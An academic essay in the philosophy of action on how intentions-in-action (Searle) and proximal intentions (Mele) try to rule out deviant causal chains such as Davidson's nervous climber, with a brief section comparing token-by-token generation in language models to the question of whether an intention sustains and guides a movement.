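# Intentions-in-action and proximal intentions: what sustains an action in humans and in language models

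## Intentions, movements and the problem of basic deviance

An intention-in-action is an intention present in the acting itself, such as a cook's intention as she stirs, as opposed to the plan to make soup that she formed on the bus home. A proximal intention is similar: it is an intention to do something now or to begin it now. John Searle set out the first notion in 1983, and Alfred Mele the second in 1992. Philosophers of action have used both to try to repair the same account of what separates raising an arm from an arm's merely going up.

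The causal theory of action holds that a bodily movement is an intentional action because certain mental states of the agent cause it. In older versions, these states are a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. Most later versions add an intention, which the desire and belief produce and which then produces the movement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, this is possibly the most widely accepted theory of intentional action, though it has always had opponents.

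Donald Davidson, who did most to establish the theory, argued in 1963 that it needed the word "cause". In the encyclopedia's example, Larry goes to Gus the Barber because he wants a haircut. He would also like a bottle of cream soda, and he believes that Gus has some. Either desire would make sense of the trip, but Davidson held that the haircut was the reason Larry went, and the soda only a reason he had, because the desire for the haircut caused him to go and the desire for the soda did not. Some opponents reply that it is enough if Larry would have gone even without the soda and would have stayed at home if he hadn't needed a haircut, and they deny that causes underlie those facts.

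If causing carries this much weight, a causal theorist has to say which causing counts, and here the theory runs into trouble.

### The climber

*Freedom to Act* (Davidson, 1973) gives the best-known counterexample to a simple causal theory of action. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This want and belief unnerve him so much that his hold loosens. The case meets all the theory's conditions, since he had a reason to loosen his hold, the reason caused his hold to loosen, and the movement was the one the reason supported. Yet he never chose to let go, and he did not do so intentionally.

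Davidson rejected the proposal that the climber's want and belief must first cause him to want to loosen his hold, and that this second want must then cause the loosening. The added step leaves two questions instead of one, namely how the first want produced the second and how the second produced the loosening. At either step, the want could have its effect by making the climber nervous.

Davidson's climber has only a belief and a want, but the problem remains if we replace the want with an intention. Geert Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, points out that the climber can form an intention to let go immediately and only then lose control of his hands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* (2002) describes a waiter who intends to startle his irascible boss by knocking over a stack of glasses. The prospect of alarming his boss unsettles the waiter so badly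 that he staggers into the stack. His intention caused the crash he intended to bring about, but he did not bring it about intentionally. The rest of the discussion concerns the version of the climber who intends to loosen his hold.

Davidson despaired of spelling out how attitudes must cause an action if they are to rationalize it. He thought that a list of conditions that ruled out every wayward causal chain would amount to a law that, given these conditions, an action of this type always follows. A serious law of that sort would have to replace the vocabulary of belief and desire with physical or behavioural terms, and he expected the search for one to fail as well. He nevertheless kept the causal theory, which was consistent because the climber example shows that causation by the right attitudes is not enough for intentional action but leaves open whether it is necessary.

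Keil defends this position under the name "Davidson's defeatism". Many other causal theorists, including Searle and Mele, have thought they could do better.

### Faults near the agent and faults further out

*Freedom to Act* also contains a case that Davidson took from Daniel Bennett. A man shoots at his intended victim and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. As with the climber, the gunman's want led to what he wanted, yet it is hard to say that he killed the victim intentionally. Unlike the climber, he did do something intentionally, since he pulled the trigger and shot at the man. The climber's loosening of his grip was not intentional under any description, so on Davidson's view he performed no action.

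Basic deviance is a faulty causal link between an intention and the bodily movement it is about, as in the climber case. In the pigs case that link is sound, and the fault lies between the movement and its effects in the world. The term "basic" is John Bishop's. Davidson spoke of internal and external chains, Mele speaks of primary and secondary deviance, and Myles Brand of antecedential and consequential waywardness. These labels do not quite coincide, as Keil observes, and the internal/external pair is the most likely to mislead. He cites Ralf Stoecker's example of a man who tries to cure his nausea with an injection. The drug does nothing, but the needle hurts him so badly that he vomits, and the vomiting cures him. The deviation occurs entirely inside his body, but the case still belongs with the pigs because he injected himself intentionally.

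When the deviance arises after the bodily movement, a fairly promising remedy is to require that events follow the agent's plan. This rules out the gunman's case, because his plan included no stampede. Keil objects that every course of events departs a little from what the agent expected, so much depends on how close the match has to be. The remedy also does little for the climber's case, because his plan may have had just one step, that his grip should loosen, and it did.

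### Before the movement and during it

Suppose that at noon the climber forms the intention to loosen his hold. Over the next three seconds he realizes what he is about to do and loses his nerve. Then his fingers begin to open, and half a second later the rope has slipped through them. Kevin Magill, in *Actions, Intentions, and Awareness and Causal Deviancy*, finds that the standard examples generally follow the same order: the intention makes the agent think about the act, the thought unsteadies him, and this unsteadiness causes the movement.

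The natural way to exclude the case is to require that the intention itself set off the opening of the fingers, with no nervousness in between. Magill discusses a version of this requirement by Dorothy Mitchell, on which the intention comes so close to the movement that the agent experiences the two together. Bishop objected that a short gap would still remain, and that at the last moment even this kind of intention might make the agent behave involuntarily in just the way intended.

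It is also unclear what "immediate" could mean, since nerve cells fire and muscles contract between the intention and the movement in every ordinary action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), an action fails to be intentional only when the intermediaries are of the wrong kind. That seems right, so a ban on intermediaries cannot be the whole answer, and the theorist still needs a way to tell the wrong kind from the right kind.

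The other place to add a requirement is the movement itself, during the half-second in which the fingers are opening. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1978 that an action is distinguished by the agent's guiding the movement as it happens, and that examining earlier causes cannot reveal this guidance. One can test for guidance by varying the circumstances. If the rope were stickier than usual, a man letting go on purpose would open his hand differently. If he noticed that a safety latch fastened the rope to his hips, he would change what he was doing. The nervous climber's hand would slip the same way in all these cases, or differ only by luck.

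An intention can initiate a movement, sustain it (keep it going) and guide it (adjust it to what the agent intends). It can play one of these causal roles without playing all three. Suppose the climber's intention keeps frightening him, and the fright keeps his fingers slack. The intention then sustains the movement, in the sense that his grip would return if he gave the intention up, but it does so through fright and does not guide the movement.

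Guidance also has problem cases. The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes an agent who uses her good right arm to push her paralysed left arm along a path. Her intention starts the left arm's movement and steers it the whole way, but she moves that arm by means of another action, as one turns on a light by flipping a switch. Requiring the intention to guide the movement throughout therefore seems better than requiring it only to start the movement, but this still needs some account of *how* the intention guides it.

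### Intentions about later and intentions about now

Several philosophers assign different intentions to the stretch of time before a movement and the stretch during it. Brozzo (2021), in *Against the Distinction Between Intentions for the Future and Intentions for the Present*, sets out the common pattern with the example of someone at a meeting who resolves to vote for a motion and, when the time comes, raises a hand. One intention covers the period from settling on the vote until just before the hand moves. Its functions are those of planning: it ends deliberation, leads to further intentions about means, and helps the person to coordinate this plan with others. A further intention is present from just before the hand moves until the action is over, and its functions are executive. It triggers the movement and sustains it. The names vary by author:

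| Author | Intention about later | Intention about now |
|---|---|---|
| John Searle (1983) | prior intention | intention-in-action |
| Myles Brand (1984) | prospective intention | immediate intention |
| Michael Bratman (1987) | future-directed intention | present-directed intention |
| Alfred Mele (1992) | distal intention | proximal intention |

Searle's and Mele's pairs of terms are the most important here because each is tied to an answer to the climber case. Searle holds that the content of an intention requires that this very intention cause what is intended, and Mele holds that a proximal intention must directly set off and sustain the movement.

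The rows of the table are not exact synonyms. Mele and colleagues (2021), for instance, apply "proximal" to intentions to do something straightaway or to start at once, and also to intentions to continue what one is already doing, such as watching a film to the end after thinking of stopping.

One reason to recognise intentions about the present is that people often act without any plan. McDowell (2011) notes that one can act intentionally on the spur of the moment, with no prior intention. If every intentional action involves an intention, the agent must in these cases have it in acting. Such intentions also help causal theorists with a worry about timing, which is that causes are supposed to precede their effects, but an intention need not precede the action. They can reply that the intention is a simultaneous cause that sustains the movement while it lasts.

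Brozzo doubts that intentions for the future and intentions for the present are two different kinds. Someone who intends to raise an arm in ten minutes, and who keeps track of the time, will intend to raise it now once the ten minutes have passed. It is hard to see why this should require a new mental state rather than the original intention. That intention also persists after the action starts. In an example of Brian O'Shaughnessy's, a man decides on Monday to swim the English Channel on Tuesday morning. If he lost that intention halfway across, he would give up and join his friends in the boat. Brozzo concludes that a separate intention for the present is superfluous if its function is what distinguishes it, and that otherwise the notion is ambiguous because it mixes timing, function and content.

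Brozzo may be right about the number of intentions, but the number makes little difference to the climber case. What an intention does during the movement matters more. The single, persisting intention she proposes also has to trigger the movement and sustain it to the end, and we can still ask whether it did so through the agent's nervousness.

### Writing one token at a time

A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, produces text in a loop. Software first splits the text so far into tokens, each a word or part of a word. The network then runs once through its layers, which is called a forward pass, and the numbers it computes along the way are its activations. The pass yields a probability for every token that could come next, usually many thousands of them. A simple procedure outside the network picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random, weighted by the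 probabilities. The program adds this token to the text and runs the network again, until the procedure picks a token that marks the end or the text reaches a length limit. A sentence of a dozen words may take fifteen or twenty passes. The network's learned settings stay the same from pass to pass. Only the text and stored results of earlier steps, known as the key-value cache, carry over.

It is not obvious which part of this loop corresponds to the opening of a hand. If it is a single token, there seems to be very little time to sustain anything, because a pass runs, the procedure picks a token, and the program does not go back to adjust it. If it is a longer stretch, such as a sentence or a line of verse, producing it can take many passes, and some internal state could in principle persist across them and shape the words as they come.

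Basic deviance would have a counterpart in language models too. Suppose that early in a rhyming line, an activation pattern represents the word "rabbit", but it disrupts the later passes so much that their output becomes erratic and "rabbit" comes out by luck. The pattern would have caused the word it represents, much as the climber's intention caused his grip to loosen. Even without deciding whether such a pattern is an intention, we can ask whether anything inside a language model sustains and guides an output while it is being produced, or whether each pass merely triggers the next token.

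## Searle's intention-in-action

John Searle first set out his account of action in a 1979 paper, *The Intentionality of Intention and Action*, and developed it in *Intentionality* (1983). He treats intending as one of many mental states that are about something, alongside believing, wanting, seeing and remembering. He calls this aboutness "Intentionality", with a capital I to distinguish it from intending to do something. He wanted to describe intentions with the tools he already used for beliefs and perceptions, and his answer to the climber case comes from that description.

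### What an intention requires

Searle relies mainly on the notion of conditions of satisfaction, which are what must be true of the world for a mental state to succeed as the kind of state it is. A belief that it is raining is satisfied only if it is raining, and a desire for rain is satisfied only if it rains. The two states differ in what Searle calls direction of fit. If the sky is clear, the belief is mistaken and the believer ought to drop it, but the desire is not mistaken. An intention has the same direction of fit as a desire, since the agent has to make the world match it.

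Chapter 3 of *Intentionality* opens with the idea that my intention to raise my arm is satisfied if and only if I raise my arm, which Searle says holds only "at first sight". Joëlle Proust, in her chapter *Action* (2003), describes two obstacles to it. The first is that intentions and actions are tied together more closely than other states and their objects, since many things happen that nobody believes or wants, but no action happens without an intention. The second is the case of the climber whose grip loosened as he intended, although he never carried out his intention.

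Searle's solution is to make causation part of what an intention requires. If I merely want my arm to go up, a friend can satisfy my desire by lifting it. But my intention to raise my arm is satisfied only if this very intention causes my arm to go up. Searle finds the same feature, causal self-reference, in perception, where the causation runs the other way. I see a flower, rather than hallucinate one, only if the flower causes this very experience.

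Searle gives the prior intention and the intention-in-action different contents. Pacherie (2000), in *The content of intentions*, sets them out for the raising of an arm. Slightly reworded, with the self-referential clause in italics, they are:

- **Prior intention:** *as a result of this prior intention*, an intention-in-action that presents my arm as going up causes my arm to go up.
- **Intention-in-action:** my arm goes up *as a result of this intention-in-action*.

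Proust puts the second of these into a formula, in which "ia" stands for the intention-in-action and "bm" for the bodily movement:

ia (this ia causes bm) CAUSES BM

The words in brackets give the content of the state. The capitals stand for what actually happens when the action succeeds. The two can come apart, since a state can require that it cause a movement and fail to cause one. The prior intention has one content nested inside another:

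pi (this pi causes [ia (this ia causes bm)])

On Searle's account, an action consists of an intention-in-action and the movement it causes. The intention-in-action is about the movement alone. The prior intention is about the whole action, which it causes without being part of it.

Searle adds that an intention-in-action is much more specific than a prior intention. A prior intention to raise my arm leaves open details such as the speed and path of the movement, which the intention-in-action has to specify. He also says that an intention-in-action *presents* the movement, while a prior intention only *represents* it. The difference is like that between seeing a flower and remembering one.

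### Acting without a plan, and trying without moving

Searle needs intentions-in-action partly because people do many things without forethought. In one of his examples, someone sits thinking about a philosophical problem, then suddenly gets up and starts pacing the room. He paces intentionally, although he did not decide to. Scratching an itch and changing gear while driving are similar. Searle says all actions have an intention-in-action, but only some also have a prior intention.

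Kent Bach, whose distinction between intentions and "executive representations" is close to Searle's, had two further reasons for counting such behaviour as action. First, it may be the only kind of action that infants and many animals can perform. Second, any action involves more than starting it, because a plan seldom settles how the agent will carry it out. Proust gives the example of a plan to take a train to Brest next week. To buy the ticket, the traveller has to point to the name on a screen, choose a departure and put a card into the machine, and each step takes movements that were not specified in the plan.

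Proust is less sure that the account suits actions done on impulse. If an intention-in-action presents only a bodily movement, the account fits walking as part of going to work. But someone who tears up a photograph in a rage intends to tear up the photograph, not just to move their hands in a certain way.

Searle's other reason is what he calls the experience of acting, the sense an agent has of doing something rather than having it happen to him. His main evidence is a case from William James. A patient with an anaesthetised arm is asked to raise it with his eyes closed. Unknown to him, someone is holding it down. When he opens his eyes, he is surprised to find that it has not moved. On Searle's reading, the patient had an intention-in-action with its usual content, but it was not satisfied because his arm did not rise. Pacherie compares this case with that of the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield's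 patients. Penfield made their hands move by applying an electrode to the motor cortex. They felt the movement but reported no experience of acting.

Together, the cases suggest that the experience of acting is different from the feeling of one's limbs moving, since each can occur without the other. They also support Searle's claim that something belonging to the action can be present when the movement is missing. They give less support to the claim that this something causes the movement when all goes well, because the patient's sense of having raised his arm might be a by-product of whatever his brain does to move an arm, with no influence on the result. According to Proust, Searle replies that the experience of trying is realized in the activity of the premotor cortex, which normally activates the motor neurons and so the muscles. If so, the experience causes the movement in the same sense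 as the brain activity does. But this is a further thesis about how minds relate to brains, and James's patient could have been just as surprised if it were false.

Bayne's *The Phenomenology of Agency* (2008) describes sceptics who deny that there is any experience of acting. Searle's account of the climber could probably survive this view. Pacherie reads him as allowing intentions-in-action that are not conscious, so an experience of acting accompanies only some of them. On Proust's reading, the conscious experience constitutes the intention, so the sceptics would be a much greater threat to Searle.

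### The climber again

In the relevant version of the case, the climber first forms an intention to loosen his hold, which Searle calls a prior intention. This intention is satisfied only if it causes an intention-in-action, which in turn causes his grip to loosen. Instead, the prior intention unnerves him and his fingers open. He never starts letting go, so there is no intention-in-action. The loosening is therefore not an action, because every action has an intention-in-action as a part. His prior intention also remains unsatisfied, even though it caused the loosening he intended.

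Searle's answer is better than requiring that nothing come between the intention and the movement, because it allows any number of nerve signals in between, so long as the chain includes an intention-in-action. Pacherie still regards the answer as partial, because Searle also has to say how a prior intention must be connected with the intention-in-action that carries it out.

The larger difficulty is that the same problem can arise after the climber has begun to let go. He then has an intention-in-action, but realizing that he is actually letting go could horrify him so much that his hand goes limp before his own effort has opened it. This intention-in-action would cause his grip to loosen, which is all that the content in Searle's formula requires. Yet, as in the original story, he would not have let go on purpose.

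Pacherie describes a case with the same structure, adapted from one of Searle's. Electrodes on a man's scalp detect the brain activity that goes with forming an intention-in-action to raise his arm. They trip a switch that turns on a magnet in the ceiling, which pulls up the metal watch on his wrist. His intention-in-action causes his arm to go up, but Searle himself is reluctant to say that the intention is satisfied.

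### Two further requirements

Chapter 4 of *Intentionality* adds two conditions to deal with deviance of this kind. The first, continuous efficacy, requires the content of the intention to keep having its effect, *as* that content, all the way to the movement. The second, planned regularity, requires the sequence of events to be reasonably regular and to go roughly as the agent planned.

Continuous efficacy rules out the climber who panics after he has begun to let go, provided we read the phrase "as that content" strictly. His panic depends on what he intends, since letting go horrifies him. But once he panics, the details of his intention make no difference to how his hand moves. His grip would have failed in the same way if he had been trying to let the rope out slowly or to open one finger at a time. If the condition required only that the movement keep depending on the intention, it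 would not exclude this case, because an intention can sustain a movement through fright alone.

On the stricter reading, Searle's condition is close to what other causal theorists call sensitivity. *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance*, a paper on attempts to repair the causal theory, defines a movement as sensitive when it responds specifically to the particular content of the state that causes it. The magnet case, at least in its simple form, also fails this test, because the magnet pulls the arm up the same way whether the man meant to raise it quickly or slowly.

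Planned regularity looks weaker when taken alone. The climber did not plan to panic, but people don't plan for their motor neurons to fire either, so the condition can't require every step to appear in the plan. If it requires only that nothing *conflict* with the plan, a climber whose whole plan is that his grip should loosen will meet that requirement. That leaves regularity, and we can imagine a climber whose hands go limp every time he begins to let go. The sequence would be regular, but he still would not be letting go intentionally.

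The condition helps with a better version of the magnet. A man might wear a device for years that reproduces every detail of the movements he intends, and rely on it as other people rely on their nerves. Both conditions would then be met, so on Searle's account he raises his arm. This seems right to mechanically minded readers and doubtful to others, but it is at least not absurd, and it explains why the one-off magnet seems so different.

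Cases are harder when the causal chain includes a second person. In Christopher Peacocke's example, a neurophysiologist reads a patient's intention from her brain and stimulates her nerves so that her body moves exactly as she intended. Every detail of the movement depends on her intention, so even the strict reading of continuous efficacy seems to count it as her action. Peacocke denies that it is her action and stipulates that the chain must not pass through another person's intentions. *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* calls this requirement arbitrary and compares a case of John Bishop's in which an assistant merely holds together the wires that join a patient's nerves. The assistant also acts intentionally, yet the patient seems to move her own body.

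Bishop proposed that if information about the movement returns to anyone's brain, the patient acts only if it returns to hers. The paper replies that the neurophysiologist could pass that information back to her too. A defender of Searle might say that the patient's intention stops being effective at the point where the neurophysiologist decides whether to comply, while the assistant doesn't decide which movements to allow. That distinguishes the two cases, but neither of Searle's conditions involves decisions, so this would be a further addition to his account.

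A more general objection is that writing "causes" into the content of an intention does not tell us which kind of causing counts. The self-referential clause specifies only what must cause what, so the panicking climber satisfies it, and the two conditions that exclude him are not part of it. Searle has a reply of sorts, because he never claimed to explain Intentionality in other terms. He says in *Intentionality* that any analysis must take place "within the circle of Intentional concepts", so he can say that a content is effective as that content without explaining this in terms of physics or physiology. But the causal theory then does not reduce acting to ordinary causation, as some may have hoped it would, and Davidson had predicted that it would not. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, concludes that philosophers should stop trying to rescue causal theories from deviance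 and start from the agent's control.

Pacherie reads Searle's intention-in-action as guiding and monitoring the movement until it is complete, but Proust finds it unclear whether Searle gives it this function at all. Searle's formula supports Proust's caution, since it requires the intention to cause the movement but includes nothing about correcting it.

### Infants, animals and the word "this"

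Causal self-reference also seems to require a great deal of the agent. A baby reaching for a rattle acts intentionally, but it is hard to believe she has a thought about her own intention and what it causes. Mele raised such doubts in *Are Intentions Self-Referential?* (1987), and Pacherie reports that David Armstrong, Tyler Burge and John McDowell made a similar complaint in 1991. These three agreed with Searle that an intention is satisfied only if it causes what is intended, but objected to his including this requirement in the intention's content, when it could simply be a fact about what it takes to satisfy an intention.

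Searle answered that his critics had confused *what* an intention represents with *how* it represents it. The sentence "my arm goes up as a result of this intention-in-action" is a theorist's description. The agent need not have the concepts of intention or cause, or be able to think about her intention. Pacherie accepts the distinction but thinks that if the baby's intention does contain the requirement in some other form, Searle ought to say what that form is.

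Pacherie tries to explain what Searle leaves unexplained by using Marc Jeannerod's work on motor representations, the brain states that prepare and steer movements. According to Jeannerod, these represent the body as a source of force and the goal in practical terms. A person may see a block as an elongated rectangle, but the motor representation that guides her reach presents the same shape as something to grasp between thumb and forefinger. Pacherie cites a patient with brain damage who could not recognise objects but shaped her hand correctly for their size and shape when she reached for them. This kind of content is non-conceptual, meaning that a person can have it without having the concepts one would use to describe it. It also changes during the action. Someone reaching for a glass begins with estimates of the path and force needed, then refines them using what she sees and feels on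 the way.

On this view, an intention-in-action represents the arm as going up through a particular process. That suggests a way to do without the word "this". If only an intention-in-action can cause that kind of process, then requiring the process to occur already requires the intention to cause it.

Pacherie tests the idea with an example. At 10:00 a person forms an intention-in-action to drink from the glass in front of her, but a loud noise startles her and she forgets about it. At 10:05 she forms the same intention again and drinks. Her movement matches what the first intention represented, but she acted only on the second. Pacherie's explanation is that the first intention includes her perception of the glass at 10:00 and represents that perception as contributing to the reaching and grasping. The 10:00 perception did not contribute, because the drinking came from a later one. The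 intention is therefore tied to its own occasion, even though it contains no thought about itself.

She concludes that Searle was right to find self-reference in the content, but wrong if he took it to be unanalyzable. Her account also gives him a better way to say which causing counts, which is that the intention must cause the movement through the process it represents. The panicking climber's fingers open, but not through the process of releasing them. How well this answer works depends on how much of the process the intention represents. If it represents only the path and speed of the fingers, panic could happen to produce the same movement. To rule that out, the content must include something about how the body produces the movement, which is why representing the body as a source of force matters so much to her proposal.

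The worry about infants and animals is harder to dismiss for prior intentions. The content of a prior intention describes the whole action, including the intention-in-action, and Pacherie accepts that forming such an intention requires action concepts and some conscious grasp of what an intention-in-action is. A creature that lacks these could therefore act intentionally without being able to plan.

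### McDowell's alternative

McDowell (2011), in *Some Remarks on Intention in Action*, rejects a claim that the critics so far have accepted, that an intention-in-action is a part of the action that causes the rest of it. His example is a woman on a kerb who intends to cross the street when the light turns green. On Searle's account, when the light changes, her prior intention starts to generate intentions-in-action about the movements of her limbs. McDowell, like Brozzo, thinks no new intention needs to appear. Her intention to cross the street *becomes* an intention in action when she sees that the time has come, and it is still an intention to cross the street.

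McDowell builds on an objection by Brian O'Shaughnessy. Halfway across, the woman intends to go on to the other side. This intention is about something she hasn't done yet, so it can't be one of Searle's intentions-in-action. Searle replied that what remains of the prior intention persists during the crossing, shrinking as she advances and continuing to generate intentions-in-action that move her legs. McDowell finds this needlessly complicated. If a single intention lasts through the crossing, then naturally less and less of what she intends lies ahead of her. The details of her steps are further forms that this intention takes, and they depend on her skill in walking. People generally don't know what their hips and knees are doing at a given moment, so it would be odd to credit them with intentions about it.

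McDowell adds that the intention in action is the acting itself, described in a way that brings out its psychological side. A prior intention becomes an intention in action as a caterpillar becomes a butterfly. On this view, no separate inner state causes the movement, so there is no causal link between intention and movement in which panic could intervene. The climber whose hand slips has not begun the action of letting go.

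McDowell uses Searle mainly as a contrast, and says he will not directly assess whether philosophy needs Searle's theory. The climber example is one reason to think it needs something similar. A causal theorist wants to know what makes the opening of a hand a case of letting go, and saying that the opening is intentional when it is an acting of the right sort doesn't help much. McDowell would probably not see this as a failure, since he doubts that we can build action out of a movement and a separate mental cause.

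James's patient is also harder for McDowell to describe than for Searle. The patient believes he raised his arm, and Searle can say that he had the same intention-in-action as anyone else who raises an arm and lacked only the movement. If the intention in action is the acting itself, McDowell can't say this, because the arm never moved. He has to describe the patient in some other way, perhaps as having tried to raise his arm or as having only seemed to. Either description may be correct. But the more the patient's trying has in common with a successful arm-raising, the more it looks like the component Searle posited.

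## Mele's proximal intention

Alfred Mele agrees with Searle that an intention present during a movement helps to cause it, but he does not make this causal role part of what the intention is about. His *Springs of Action* (1992) starts from the functions of intentions, meaning what they ordinarily do to bring about behaviour. On this approach, the climber's intention caused his grip to loosen, but not in the way intentions normally produce actions.

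### Being settled on acting now

According to Mele, an intention combines a plan with an attitude towards it. The plan is the intention's content, and the attitude is being settled on carrying it out, though the agent may still change her mind. A plan alone does not motivate action, since people can admire a plan or find it too complicated without any inclination to execute it. Even wanting to carry out a plan does not amount to intending to. In one of Mele's examples, Ed wants to retaliate for an insult more than he wants to let it go, and he knows himself well enough to expect that he will. But he has moral qualms and is still deliberating, so he does not yet intend to retaliate. Mele concludes that intentions are not just combinations of desires and beliefs.

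A proximal intention is an intention to do something now. Some intentions are partly proximal and partly distal, such as an intention to watch a whole film, starting now. A proximal intention does not have to come from a decision. Mele unlocks his office door every morning out of habit, and he intends to unlock it without first deciding to. If he heard a fight inside, he might pause and decide whether to unlock the door or walk away.

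Shepherd, in *The Contours of Control*, follows Mele in holding that a minimal plan represents only a basic action, such as closing a hand, which the agent does not do by doing something else. Larger plans also represent the route to the goal. A basketball player's plan might be to square up to the basket, find the rim, aim just beyond its front edge, follow through and make the shot. Plans also vary with skill. Shepherd imagines a professional and a casual darts player who both intend to hit a triple twenty. As they step up to throw, they will probably form different proximal intentions, because the professional's plan may cover his stance, his grip and where he directs his attention.

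Several philosophers doubt that a proximal intention accompanies every intentional action. Ann Bumpus ties intentions to planning and to working out means to ends, and thinks many spontaneous actions involve no intention. Marcela Herdova argues that when people in neuroscience experiments arbitrarily press one of two buttons, their supposed proximal intentions have too few of the usual functions to count as intentions.

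Mele, Nadelhoffer and Khoudary (2021), in *Folk psychology and proximal intentions*, looked at how ordinary speakers describe such cases. They gave 197 people short stories and asked them to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). In one story, Beth slams on her brakes to avoid a dog, and her lunch falls to the floor. The statement that she intended to brake averaged 5.94, and the statement that she braked intentionally averaged 6.32. The corresponding statements about making her lunch fall averaged 1.50 and 1.60. For a student who presses whichever button he feels like pressing, the averages were 6.27 and 6.28.

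So people readily say that an agent intends to do something even when the agent has had no time or need to plan. This is a problem for Bumpus if her claim is about the ordinary concept. But the ratings cannot show that a separate state caused Beth's foot to move. Mele holds that whether a proximal intention plays a role in every intentional action is partly a question for neuroscience.

### Setting off the movement and keeping it going

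According to Mele, acquiring a proximal intention initiates an action, and continuing to have the intention sustains it. Shepherd (2017), in *Skilled Action and the Double Life of Intention*, describes intentions in much the same way and adds that their continuance also guides the action to completion. Di Nucci reports Davidson's point that causes must be events. Mele's distinction fits this point because acquiring an intention is an event that can start an action, while having one is a state that can last for minutes.

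The plan explains which action follows. Someone who acquires an intention to order a hamburger and fries orders those rather than a salad because that is what the plan represents. The plan also lets the agent guide her action by comparing her progress with it. In Mele's example, Bob is checking his bank account online, and the information that he has entered his ID helps prompt him to enter his password.

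Initiating needs the most care, because in a sense the climber's intention also initiated the loosening of his grip. Mele therefore requires that acquiring the intention be the *proximate* cause of the motor commands, meaning that nothing comes between the two. Motor commands are the signals the brain sends to make muscles contract. If acquiring the intention makes the agent nervous, and the nervousness then moves his hand, this requirement fails.

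Mele's condition is more plausible than one that forbids anything between the intention and the movement, because it allows the nerve signals and muscle contractions that follow the motor commands. It also addresses Bishop's worry that an intention might make someone behave involuntarily at the last moment, since such an intention would not have set off the commands directly. But physiologists may well find several steps between whatever realizes the intention and the first motor command. Mele's condition then has to permit the steps that belong to the ordinary working of the motor system while excluding nervousness, and the word "proximate" is not enough to distinguish them.

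Magill has a different objection to intentions that cause movements so directly. Philosophers chose intentions as the right kind of cause partly because they thought of intentions as reasons for acting. But a state that produces movement at once leaves the agent no time to consider or endorse anything, so it is hard to see how it could be a reason. This is probably not a serious problem for Mele, who gives intentions an executive function. Agents have usually finished any practical reasoning by the time they have a proximal intention.

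Magill proposes that the right kind of cause is a mechanism that responds to the agent's attitudes but of which she is not directly aware. Because she is not aware of it, she cannot become nervous about it. Mele's proximal intentions, by contrast, can have distressing side effects, since an agent can notice that she is about to do something dreadful. Mele therefore has to insist that these side effects not be what moves the hand.

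### The philosopher and the glass

In Mele's own example, as Shepherd retells it, a philosopher intends to knock over a glass to distract a commentator. The intention upsets him so much that his hand shakes uncontrollably and knocks the glass over by accident. Suppose the intention is proximal and he plans to sweep his right hand into the glass. The times below are invented to show where each condition applies.

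| Time | What happens | Mele's conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | He acquires the intention to knock the glass over now. | He has a proximal intention with a suitable plan, so nothing has failed. |
| 0.2 s | The intention upsets him, and his brain sends no commands for the sweep. | The intention has not initiated anything yet. It has produced distress instead of motor commands. |
| 1.0 s | His hand begins to shake. | The proximate-cause condition fails, because distress came between the intention and the movement. |
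| 1.0–1.8 s | The shaking continues while he still intends to knock the glass over. | The intention sustains the shaking only through his distress. It does not guide his hand, which would shake in the same way wherever the glass stood. |
| 1.8 s | His hand hits the glass, which falls. | He gets the result he planned without having followed the plan. |

At 0.2 seconds, the philosopher might still steady himself and sweep his hand into the glass a second later, and he would then knock it over intentionally. But acquiring the intention at 0.0 seconds would not have directly triggered the commands. Mele could reply that the philosopher acquires a new proximal intention when he steadies himself, or that an intention that has lasted a second can trigger the commands itself. The second reply seems more natural, because the philosopher never changed his mind. It would also suit Brozzo, who doubts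 that acting requires a new intention. If Mele gives that reply, the condition should say that the intention directly causes the commands, whether or not the philosopher has only just acquired it.

Nervousness can also be present without coming between the intention and the movement. Shepherd describes Nic, a basketball player who normally makes 91 per cent of his free throws but misses a crucial one in front of a screaming crowd. Nic's nerves may spoil his aim, but he still throws the ball intentionally. His nervousness interferes with a movement that his intention started, whereas the philosopher's nervousness itself starts his hand moving.

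In a variant of the story, the philosopher begins his sweep at 0.3 seconds, becomes horrified at 0.5 seconds and loses control, and his shaking hand hits the glass at 0.8 seconds. The start of the movement satisfies the proximate-cause condition, but he still doesn't knock the glass over intentionally. The climber who panicked after he had begun to let go raised the same problem for Searle. Mele needs the intention's other two roles, sustaining and guiding, to deal with it.

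### Movements too brief to correct

A flick of the finger may be over before any feedback from it reaches the brain. If so, the agent cannot correct it, and it is unclear how her intention could sustain it, since the flick would finish the same way even if she dropped the intention just after it began. Yet people flick switches and tap keys intentionally. A language model's output of a single token raises a similar difficulty.

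Frankfurt, whose notion of guidance belongs to a rival approach, held that guidance requires only a readiness to intervene. A driver coasting downhill may be happy with the car's speed and direction and never touch the controls, but he is still guiding the car if he would intervene when necessary. This accounts for longer movements that happen to need no correction, but not for the flick, where the agent could not intervene.

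*Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* quotes Bishop's version of the feedback requirement, which is more useful here. This version applies only if the mechanism behind a movement involves feedback, so a movement without feedback can still be intentional if it is sensitive to what the agent intends. Mele can likewise require an intention to sustain a movement only when the movement lasts long enough to depend on that intention. The plan can also guide a flick in advance by fixing its force and direction, so that if the agent had planned a harder flick, the flick would have been harder.

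This seems a fair reply, but it means granting that sustaining is not necessary for every intentional movement. With a flick, everything depends on how the movement starts. It also matters whether the intention selects the motor commands or merely triggers them, since an intention could directly trigger commands for a movement that was not part of the plan.

### Tremors that match the plan

In *Intentional Action, Deviance, and Causation*, Barry (2009) describes a case in which nervousness produces a movement very like the intended one. Robyn wants her cat Kim off the windowsill and intends to wave a hand in Kim's face. She knows that Kim lashes out when made to do things, and the thought of this unnerves her so much that her hand shakes. Kim sees the shaking hand and jumps down.

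In Barry's version, nervousness starts the movement, so the proximate-cause condition excludes it. But suppose Robyn begins to wave properly before her nerves take over. Her hand then shakes exactly as fast and as widely as she meant to wave it, and it would stop if she gave up the intention, because she would have nothing left to fear. Her intention directly initiated the movement and keeps it going, and the movement matches her plan, but she is not waving intentionally once the tremor takes over.

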